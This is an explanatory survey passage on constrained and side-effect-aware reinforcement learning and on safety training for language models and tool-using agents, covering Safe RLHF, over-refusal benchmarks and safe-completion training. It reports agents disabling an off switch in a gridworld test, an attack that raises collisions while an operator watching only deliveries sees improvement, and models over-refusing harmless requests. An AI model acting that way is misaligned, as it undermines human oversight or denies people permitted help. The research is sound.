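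## Harms the cost leaves out and conditions training did not cover

A policy that meets its cost budget has limited the harm its designer wrote down, in the conditions it trained in. It may still do other kinds of harm, and a constraint can even add to them. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by three paths:

| Path | Reward | Recorded cost | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, through a marked hazard | 10 | 1 | Survives |
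| Detour to the left | 9 | 0 | Breaks |
| Detour to the right | 8.5 | 0 | Survives |

Breaking the vase affects neither the reward nor the cost. Trained on reward alone, the robot drives through the hazard without breaking the vase. With a cost budget of zero, the best policy turns left to avoid the hazard and breaks the vase. A designer who looks only at return and cost will think the robot has become perfectly safe and lost just a tenth of its reward.

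### Moving the problem from reward to cost

Critics of constrained training expect this kind of failure, because a designer can leave something out of a cost as easily as out of a reward. Ray and colleagues summarise the criticism as saying that constrained training is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". The alignment problem is how to make an agent act as its user intends.

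They reply that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn, because algorithms that use a problem's known structure generally need less data. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards.

Suppose the designer now wants the robot to push boxes. The old reward doesn't help with this task, but a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard still applies unchanged, as Ray and colleagues would predict. Reusing the cost saves the designer from writing the same prohibitions again, but it also carries over the omission, so the robot can still break vases without incurring any cost while pushing boxes.

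The designer could add the vase to the cost, but that would not cover the lamps, cables and sleeping cat that may also be in the room, or the different things in the next room.

### Penalising side effects without listing them

A side-effect penalty discourages a robot from changing its surroundings more than the task requires, without a list of what it must not touch. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward at every step:

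r − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, which is also why Ray and colleagues object to reversibility rules. For example, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. But the designer again has to choose the penalty's weight in advance.

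Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states y. R(s; y) is γ_r^N, where N is the fewest steps the robot needs to get from s to y. If chance plays a part, R is the best achievable average of γ_r^N. If the robot can never reach y, R is 0. With γ_r = 1, R is 1 for every state that the robot is certain to reach eventually.

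Take a floor of two by two cells, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a vase in the third corner and nothing in the fourth. Driving into the vase breaks it. While the vase is whole, the robot can be in three cells, and once it is broken, the robot can be in all four. That makes seven states. A robot that hasn't broken the vase can still reach all seven, but afterwards it can reach only four. These are the penalties for the robot's first move, compared with staying at the start, before multiplying by β:

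| First move | States still reachable | Penalty, γ_r = 1 | Penalty, γ_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Into the clear corner | 7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Into the vase | 4 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.39 |

The penalty comes entirely from the three states that the robot can no longer reach, not from a rule about vases. If the path through the vase earned 1 more than the other path, any β above 7/3 would protect the vase when γ_r = 1 and the penalty applies once. With γ_r = 0.9, even a harmless move has a small penalty, because it takes the robot further from some states.

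A simpler measure depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state, so it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it on a robot that has to move a box out of its way. The robot ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the original state even if it pushes the box somewhere harmless. The simpler measure therefore gave the robot no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck for good. Relative reachability did, because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

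### Penalties that cause new harm

The choice of baseline state matters as much as the measure. Using the state at the start of the episode can penalize the robot for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The robot only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

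Behaviour was scored from 0, for taking the dish, to 1, for leaving it alone. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as the baseline scored 0, so the penalty caused the interference it was supposed to prevent.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing all episode. This removes the reason to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it gives the robot a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so a whole vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The robot took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back. It scored 0 with discounted relative reachability, compared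 with 0.98 without any penalty.

Both scores are averages over 20 seeds. For each penalty and test, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β and kept the best, so a bad choice of β probably doesn't explain the failures.

Their preferred baseline is the state that would have followed if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot then receives one penalty for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. With this baseline, relative reachability did well on all three tests.

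A penalty that compares an action's result with the result of doing nothing has two weaknesses. It can miss damage that happens later, as when a robot puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks further along. Krakovna and colleagues catch this by simulating what would happen with and without the action, which requires a model of the environment. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty doesn't discourage a robot driver from spilling it.

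### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is 49 pairs on the small floor and far too many in a realistic environment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises actions that change how well the robot could do on these extra rewards. A later version of the formula is

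R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward and n is the number of extra rewards. Q_i(s, a) is the most of extra reward i that the robot could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. λ is a fixed weight, not a multiplier that training adjusts to meet a budget.

Random rewards can protect a vase because breaking it may put the state with the highest reward out of reach. On the small floor, a random reward function gives each of the seven states a random number. A patient robot earns the most by going to the state with the highest number and staying there. The vase is whole in three of the seven states, so breaking it rules out the best state with a probability of 3/7. With five random functions, the probability that at least one loses its best state is 1 − (4/7)⁵, or 94%. Turner and colleagues found that five such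 functions were enough in a gridworld where a crate could get stuck in a corner.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage actions such as a robot disabling its off switch when it is about to be switched off. Disabling the switch means the robot can collect more of every extra reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a test of this kind by Krakovna and colleagues, with total inaction as the baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. However, penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

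A strong penalty can stop the robot from working at all. In the original gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the robot can't collect any extra reward. Turner and colleagues scaled the penalty so that losing all of that extra reward counts as 1. The goal has a reward of 1, so reaching it is worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight, or 0.33 at their usual λ of 0.67. Above λ = 1, the robot never reached the goal.

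### SafeLife

These gridworlds have dozens of states, and each contains one side effect that its designers planned. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a much harder test and noted that side-effect penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It may earn reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but green patterns, which are easy to damage by accident, don't affect its reward.

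Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP on four SafeLife tasks. With billions of states, a separate random number for each state would be too hard to learn from, so they used a single extra reward and built it as follows:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps.
2. A neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the extra reward.
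3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of that reward the agent could collect from each position.
4. The agent trained on the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The gradual increase lets the agent learn the task before the penalty becomes strong. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Here are AUP's results relative to PPO trained on the task reward alone:

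| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, although the agent had no information about green cells. The higher rewards reflect better learning, as in the Doom task where a penalty for overloading improved deliveries. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may happen to guide the agent towards good play.

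They also tested a penalty on any difference from the starting grid. On the three tasks where little changed on its own, agents trained with this penalty caused about as few side effects as AUP agents, or fewer, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, they wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Like the sushi robot, they were penalized for changes they hadn't caused.

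The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall reduction. In a separate experiment on the easy building task, with newly generated grids, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's with the same AUP settings, instead of 27.8%. The results in the table also come from the grids the agents trained on, eight at a time. When every episode used a new grid, side effects tended to be higher, but even the worst version of AUP had fewer than PPO.

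Four or eight random rewards also did worse than one, although the explanation for why AUP works implies that more should give better protection. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. The score covers only green cells, so it can't show whether AUP would prevent other kinds of damage.

### Learning the cost from people

Instead of a general penalty, designers can try to learn what people consider unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* trains a cost function on pairs of recorded episodes, with a label for which of the two is better, and on separate labels that mark each episode as safe or unsafe. In the standard preference model, the probability that a person prefers episode 1 is

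1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned costs of the two episodes. Training adjusts the cost function to make the recorded choices probable.

This mainly teaches the model to rank episodes correctly, but a cost budget limits their average cost. Suppose the budget is 20, nine episodes have a true cost of 5 and one has a true cost of 200. The average is 24.5, over budget. Learned costs of 5 for the nine and 60 for the tenth would still rank and label the episodes correctly, but would average only 10.5. A policy trained on these learned costs could break the real constraint while appearing to be well under budget. The paper argues that such long tails are common, because a robot that has just hit one obstacle is often about to hit another.

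The paper's remedy is a "dead zone", which requires the learned cost of an unsafe episode to exceed the limit by a margin. During policy training, people label some new episodes, and the algorithm adjusts the margin until the share it predicts to be unsafe matches the share people labeled unsafe.

The paper compares this method with the standard model, with an earlier method called RLSF and with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the real cost. The table gives return and true cost, averaged over five seeds:

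| Task and limit | Real cost | Standard model | RLSF | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, 20 | 23.5, 20.7 | 24.3, 27.0 | 5.8, 8.2 | 23.4, 18.5 |
| Pushing a box, 35 | 4.8, 36.2 | 4.1, 41.9 | 1.1, 20.1 | 3.2, 34.9 |
| Pressing buttons, 40 | 9.0, 38.3 | 9.0, 50.8 | −2.0, 4.3 | 8.7, 37.5 |

Policies trained on the standard model went 20% to 35% over the true limit. Policies trained with RLSF were too cautious, probably because it overestimated costs, and they lost most of their return. The learned cost therefore affected behaviour at least as much as the constraint did. Checking these policies against the learned cost instead of the true one would miss both errors.

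The dead zone came close to the results with the real cost, but under favourable conditions. The method assumes that people label episodes correctly and consistently. An episode also counts as safe whenever its true cost is within the limit, so the labels omit any harm that the true cost omits, such as a broken vase. In principle, people could label breaking a vase as unsafe even if nobody had thought of vases in advance. Testing that would require labels from people who judge the whole scene.

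Demonstrations are another way to learn unwritten rules. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* gave several methods 40 recordings of a person steering a simulated robot without incurring any cost. The methods never saw the costs. Two of them, ICRL and VICRL, infer a constraint that the person seems to have followed and then train a policy under it, using PPO. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, is based on SAC and replaces part of the task reward with a penalty in states that look unlike the demonstrations. These are the results on two tasks, with three seeds each:

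| Policy | Reaching goals: return, cost | Circling inside a boundary: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, same settings as VICRL | 26.7, 57.2 | 32.6, 408.7 |
| VICRL | 21.9, 63.0 | 26.3, 5.5 |
| SAC | 27.5, 49.2 | 58.8, 392.2 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3, 34.2 | 27.1, 29.3 |
| Human | 11.4, 0 | 24.3, 0 |

VICRL learned the fixed boundary well. Its cost was almost 99% lower than PPO's, and its return was about a fifth lower. It had no clear benefit on the goal task, where the hazards move each episode. Its cost there was 63, compared with 57 for plain PPO, and the results varied widely between seeds. The paper compares VICRL with SAC, which had a cost of 49, and this makes VICRL look more harmful than the comparison with PPO does.

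On the goal task, SafeQIL's cost was 30% lower than SAC's, but its return was 81% lower, which is a worse trade-off than simply doing less of the task. The person earned twice SafeQIL's return with zero cost, so the task didn't require such a low return for safety. A policy that treats unfamiliar states as dangerous will avoid safe places that the person happened not to visit.

### No margin for change

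Even a complete and correct cost covers only the conditions in which the designer measures it. The best policy under a binding budget spends all of it, so any change that makes accidents more likely will put the policy over budget. Suppose the delivery robot trains on dry floors, where 40% of trips by the short route end in a collision, and then works on wet floors, where 50% do:

| Policy | Return | Collisions per 1,000 trips, dry | Collisions per 1,000 trips, wet |
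|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10 | 400 | 500 |
| Trained with a budget of 0.1 | 7 | 100 | 125 |
| Trained with a budget of 0.08 | 6.8 | 80 | 100 |

A designer who wants to stay within a budget of 0.1 on wet floors can train with a budget of 0.08 and give up 0.2 of the return, but must guess how much worse conditions will get. On wet floors, the policy trained with a budget of 0.1 exceeds it but still has only a quarter as many collisions as the unconstrained policy. A test under new conditions should therefore compare the policy with both its budget and the unconstrained policy.

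A policy that observes its remaining budget and switches to the long route after its first collision is less sensitive to this change. The policy stays within budget however wet the floor is, as long as the long route is safe.

A constrained policy saves time by passing close to hazards, so a sensor error that slightly shifts its estimated position can take it into one, as a wet floor can. The same error makes less difference to a policy that already drives through hazards.

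*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), by Liu, Guo and colleagues, is an early study of this problem. They considered an attacker who slightly alters what a trained policy observes, and proposed two attacks, one to increase cost and one to increase reward. Both made policies unsafe, but the second is harder to notice because the policy keeps performing well. For example, if an attacker tricks the delivery robot into always taking the short route, its return rises from 7 to 10 and its collisions rise from 100 to 400 per 1,000 trips. An operator who monitors only deliveries would think the robot had improved. As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained policies on altered observations.

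More recent work on altered observations doesn't necessarily address this danger. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) treat robustness as a constraint. Their policy must keep its return above a minimum even under the worst alteration an attacker can make, and training adjusts a multiplier λ to enforce this. They show that earlier methods correspond to keeping λ fixed. But the constraint concerns only return, so an attack that raises both return and collisions would not violate it.

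Andam and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the expected return can change when a policy's action probabilities change. The same inequality holds with costs in place of rewards:

change in expected cost ≤ 2c_max/(1 − γ)² · D

Here c_max is the highest cost per step, and D is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states that the original policy visits. Like CPO's guarantee, this bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1, it exceeds the highest possible discounted cost once D is above 0.005. A designer has to test a policy with sensor noise to find out how the noise affects it.

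Conditions can also change during training because the policy changes. The preference paper tested a version of its method that learned the cost entirely from episodes recorded in advance. As the policy improved, it could reach situations that those episodes covered poorly. On the goal task, the policy's true cost was 22.7 without new labels during training and 18.5 with them, against a limit of 20. On the pushing task, the costs were 37.5 without new labels and 34.9 with them, against a limit of 35, though that difference is smaller than the spread between seeds.

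A learned prohibition may not transfer easily to other tasks, because the learned cost was already unreliable when only the policy changed. To test this directly, researchers could learn a cost on one task and reuse it unchanged on another. A hand-written rule such as "1 for each step in a hazard" avoids this problem as long as the robot's sensors can still detect hazards.

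## Language models trained with safety objectives

Developers can train a language model with the same reinforcement learning setup as a delivery robot. The model is the policy, and the conversation so far is the state. When the model operates software as an agent, an action can be a tool call, such as a command to delete a file or send a payment.

| In a control task | In a language model |
|---|---|
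| State | The conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls |
| Action | A response or a tool call |
| Reward | The score from a preference model, which learns from people's choices between responses |
| Cost | The score from a harm model, or a check against a written rule |
| Unconstrained baseline | The same model trained for helpfulness alone |

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward usually arrives only after the last token, so it is simpler to treat the whole response as one action.

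A language model's harm rate means little unless the mix of test prompts is known, just as a robot's results depend on the mix of starting points. If one prompt in twenty asks for something harmful, a model that always complies gives harmful help in 5% of its responses. If every prompt asks for something harmful, the same model's harm rate would be 100%.

### A KL penalty preserves whatever was there

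Most training of this kind includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* is one of several papers that combine this penalty with a safety constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the problem as

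maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is the prompt, y the response, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. (The paper writes the budget as τ.)

Suppose a harmful answer to some prompt has a reward of 1, a refusal has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Without the constraint, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the reference model gave the harmful answer 50% of the time, the trained model gives it 73% of the time, and if the reference model gave it 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 2.7% of the time.

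The KL penalty is the same in both cases and doesn't depend on harm. A cost budget that allows harmful answers 10% of the time would bring the first model down to 10% and leave the second, which starts at 1%, unchanged. A weak KL penalty doesn't preserve existing safety. At β = 0.1, the second model would end up giving the harmful answer more than 99% of the time.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences, often with a single preference label for each pair of responses. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split that label in two and turned the harm half into a constraint. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that followed instructions but often gave harmful answers, and repeated these steps for three rounds:

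1. Collect prompts and sample three to six responses to each. From the second round on, researchers also wrote attacks that made the current model misbehave.
2. Ask crowdworkers to mark each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response has to pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
3. Ask them to rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.
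4. Train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and the safety labels.
5. Train the language model with PPO to increase the reward, while a Lagrange multiplier λ adjusts the weight on the cost.

The cost model's training loss has two parts, leaving out a small regularisation term:

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − [log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) + log σ(s_l · C(y_l))]

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the more harmful response, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first part trains the model to rank responses, and the second sets the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero, which is necessary for setting a budget.

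Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Safe responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average exactly −3, so a model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten could still meet the stricter limit.

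They also split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost and divided the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the weight on the penalty stayed at β/2 however large λ became. The second round used the first round's model as its reference, so the same penalty now kept the policy close to a safer model.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model as more helpful than Alpaca-7B, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players.

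These figures combine the effect of the constraint with that of three rounds of new prompts, new labels and training for helpfulness, because the baseline, Alpaca-7B, had no RLHF. The evaluation prompts also included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, and these probably resembled the attacks used in training.

Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the constraint. In one, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses and trained with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved considerably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Because this experiment changed both the labels and the training objective, it is stronger evidence for separating helpfulness from harmlessness than for using a budget.

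The Safe RLHF paper also reports an experiment that kept the reward and cost separate but fixed the weight on the cost, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. The run at 0.01 is nearly a helpfulness-only baseline. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. Only seven weights were tested, so another fixed weight might have matched Safe RLHF.

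*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a high-probability guarantee.

### Over-refusal and paired prompts

A language model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, like the robot that never leaves its depot. Evaluators can detect this kind of safety by measuring the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

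Testers often measure it with pairs of prompts that share a topic and much of their wording but differ in what they ask for. Suppose two models produce these results on the same pairs:

| Model | Harmful versions refused | Harmless versions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| B | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

On the harmful prompts alone, B looks slightly safer. The harmless versions show that B refuses mostly because of the topic.

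*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts, one harmless and one harmful, about the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Other harmless prompts use an alarming word in an innocent context, such as "liquidate assets" in venture capital. Training on the pairs sharply reduced over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) on new prompts, while the refusal rate for harmful prompts stayed high.

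An agent that fails a task, like a robot that doesn't move, may lack the skill. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore counts a failure as over-refusal only if the task was harmless and authorised and the agent stopped or avoided a required step while a safe way forward still existed. Ordinary failures count only if the record shows that the agent misjudged safety or permission.

Over-refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, warns that these rates depend heavily on the benchmark, the judge and the mix of prompts. The classic over-refusal prompt sets have also become so easy that they can hardly separate one recent model from another. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on ten public prompt sets and found results on the classic over-refusal sets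 close to saturated.

### Budgets for harm and refusal together

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) set two limits on a small model that reads text and images. The model could help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones, and each limit had its own multiplier. Because each rate covers only one kind of prompt, neither depends on how many harmful prompts the training set contains.

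The training algorithm was a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common for language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, four in this case, and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a safety penalty. Suppose four responses to a harmful prompt have harm scores p of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p. At λ = 0, the standardised advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. At λ = 3, the differences in reward and the standard deviation are both four times as large, so the advantages are the same. In Han's runs with standard GRPO, the multiplier on harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model any safer.

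A second problem came from the model that scored the responses. It ranked them well but overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so a true refusal rate of 2% looked like 18%. The multiplier on refusals kept rising, and training pushed the model to refuse less when it was already well within budget. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses and standardised the reward and each penalty separately, which lets λ take effect. These are averages over three seeds:

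| Training | Harmful help | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The harm figures come from about 1,000 adversarial prompts, and the over-refusal figures from only 100 harmless ones. On a larger set of 400 harmless prompts, over-refusal was at most 2%.

This comparison isolates the effect of the budget well, because Han's version of GRPO reduces to the standard algorithm when there is no budget. It doesn't show the effect of having a safety objective at all. The "no budget" model was also rewarded for avoiding harmful help, so there was no helpfulness-only baseline.

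Han also tested a slack budget in runs with a different scorer. With a harm budget of 20%, λ rose briefly and returned to zero, and the model gave harmful help on 12.0% of prompts, compared with 12.2% without a budget. Budgets of 10% and 5% lowered this to 7.6% and 6.5%. These figures come from single runs. Across three seeds, the 10% budget clearly reduced harmful help in two and barely reduced it in the third.

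The trained policy also depended on how the multiplier λ changed during training. In the run with the 10% budget, λ peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42. Training with λ fixed at 1.42 from the start left harmful help at 12.0%, while fixing it at 2 gave 8.1%. After only 80 updates, the final λ was evidently a poor guide to how strongly the policy had been penalized during training.

Han also tried instructing the model to decline harmful requests instead of training it. Harmful help fell to 5.0%, about the same as with the corrected budgets, but the model refused 25% of the 100 harmless prompts instead of 4%. A test of harm alone would not have shown this difference. The study is a preprint by one author, and its main results come from one model with 2 billion parameters.

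### From refusals to safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this can be, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

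Their replacement, safe-completion training, judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing and a safer way to reach the same goal. Suppose a question has both innocent and dangerous uses:

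| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions, clearly dangerous | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete answer with a borderline detail | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The general explanation scores higher than both the dangerous answer and the bare refusal, as intended, but the borderline answer scores highest. The product has no budget and no λ, so the permitted amount of harm depends on how severely the graders score borderline cases.

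Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a controlled pair of models. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, automatic graders found that safe-completion training improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and kept it similar when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. Human reviewers then judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

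| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures exclude ties. Only the controlled pair isolates the effect of the training method, because GPT-5 Thinking also differed from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could have made it safer or more helpful. The two pairs gave similar results, which suggests but doesn't prove that the training method explains much of the difference between GPT-5 Thinking and o3.

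The controlled models' unsafe answers also tended to be less severe after safe-completion training than after refusal training. The share of all responses that reviewers called clearly unsafe was a third lower. But on malicious prompts about illicit activity, the automatic graders found slightly more violations after safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues think were probably minor.

The automatic helpfulness scores somewhat favour the new method, because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with alternatives, which safe-completion training also rewards, gets a higher one. The human reviewers' ratings are better evidence, because the reviewers used their own judgement and never saw OpenAI's policy. Neither model in the controlled pair was trained for helpfulness alone, so the experiment compares two safety objectives and can't show how a model trained with either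 would differ from one trained with none.

### Agents that use tools

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did include a baseline trained only for the task. Their agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different mixtures of recorded examples, for the same number of training steps:

| Training examples | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
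|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Plus avoiding a hazard and finishing the task | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Plus refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Plus more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| Plus both hazards and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The refusals had by far the largest effect on attacks, although they made up only 81 of the 2,740 examples in the full mixture. Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals lowered task success by 6.5 points and did not noticeably increase the number of attacks avoided.

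This is one of the cleanest comparisons for a language model, because the starting model and the amount of training stayed the same and only the examples changed. But the safety training was supervised imitation, with no reinforcement learning or cost budget. An attack counts as avoided whether the agent refuses or fails, so the figures don't measure how often the agent recognised the danger.

Kang and colleagues then trained the last model further with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. The model therefore kept most of its safety behaviour after this amount of training, even though the reward did not measure safety.

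Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used reinforcement learning for the safety training itself. Their reward combines scores for the choice of tools, the information sent to those tools, the safety of the final response and its helpfulness. They compared it with two simpler rewards. A rule-based reward gives credit on harmful prompts only if the agent refuses and uses no tool, and another reward is a safe-or-unsafe verdict from a separate guard model. All three used GRPO. Risk here is the average of four tests of harmful behaviour:

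| Training | Qwen3-8B: risk, tool-use score | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk, tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7, 83.7 | 37.1, 68.4 |
| Rule-based reward | 24.2, 80.8 | 24.6, 0.0 |
| Guard model's verdict | 26.0, 79.2 | 20.7, 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9, 79.5 | 28.2, 71.0 |

The guard model's verdict produced the safest version of GLM-4.7-Flash when judged by risk alone, but that version and the one trained with the rule-based reward had both stopped working. Loye and colleagues found that such models repeated text or failed to call tools, and two more seeds of each run had the same result. A language model can therefore fail in the same way as the simulated hand that stopped moving, and this failure shows up only in the tool-use score.

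Comparing the three rewards on one model shows the effect of the reward fairly well. Comparing a trained model with the untrained one shows the effect of the safety reward less clearly, because training also introduced new prompts, new tool environments and further training. Of the 2,353 training prompts, 2,000 were harmful and only 118 were clearly harmless, and this mix could itself encourage refusals.

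*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) treats refusal as an action that the agent can choose like any other tool. In its framework, MOSAIC, the agent makes a plan, checks its safety when that seems necessary, and then acts or refuses. During training, a judge model compares pairs of complete records of attempts at the same task, so it can rank an immediate refusal above an attempt that follows a malicious instruction and stops halfway.

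They tested it on AgentHarm, a set of paired tasks that differ only in intent. The table gives refusal rates before and after:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 87% | 13%, 15% | 61, 72 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86%, 89% | 13%, 23% | 73, 66 points |
| Phi-4 | 94%, 88% | 43%, 19% | 51, 69 points |
| GPT-4o, framework without training | 0%, 92% | 0%, 19% | 0, 73 points |

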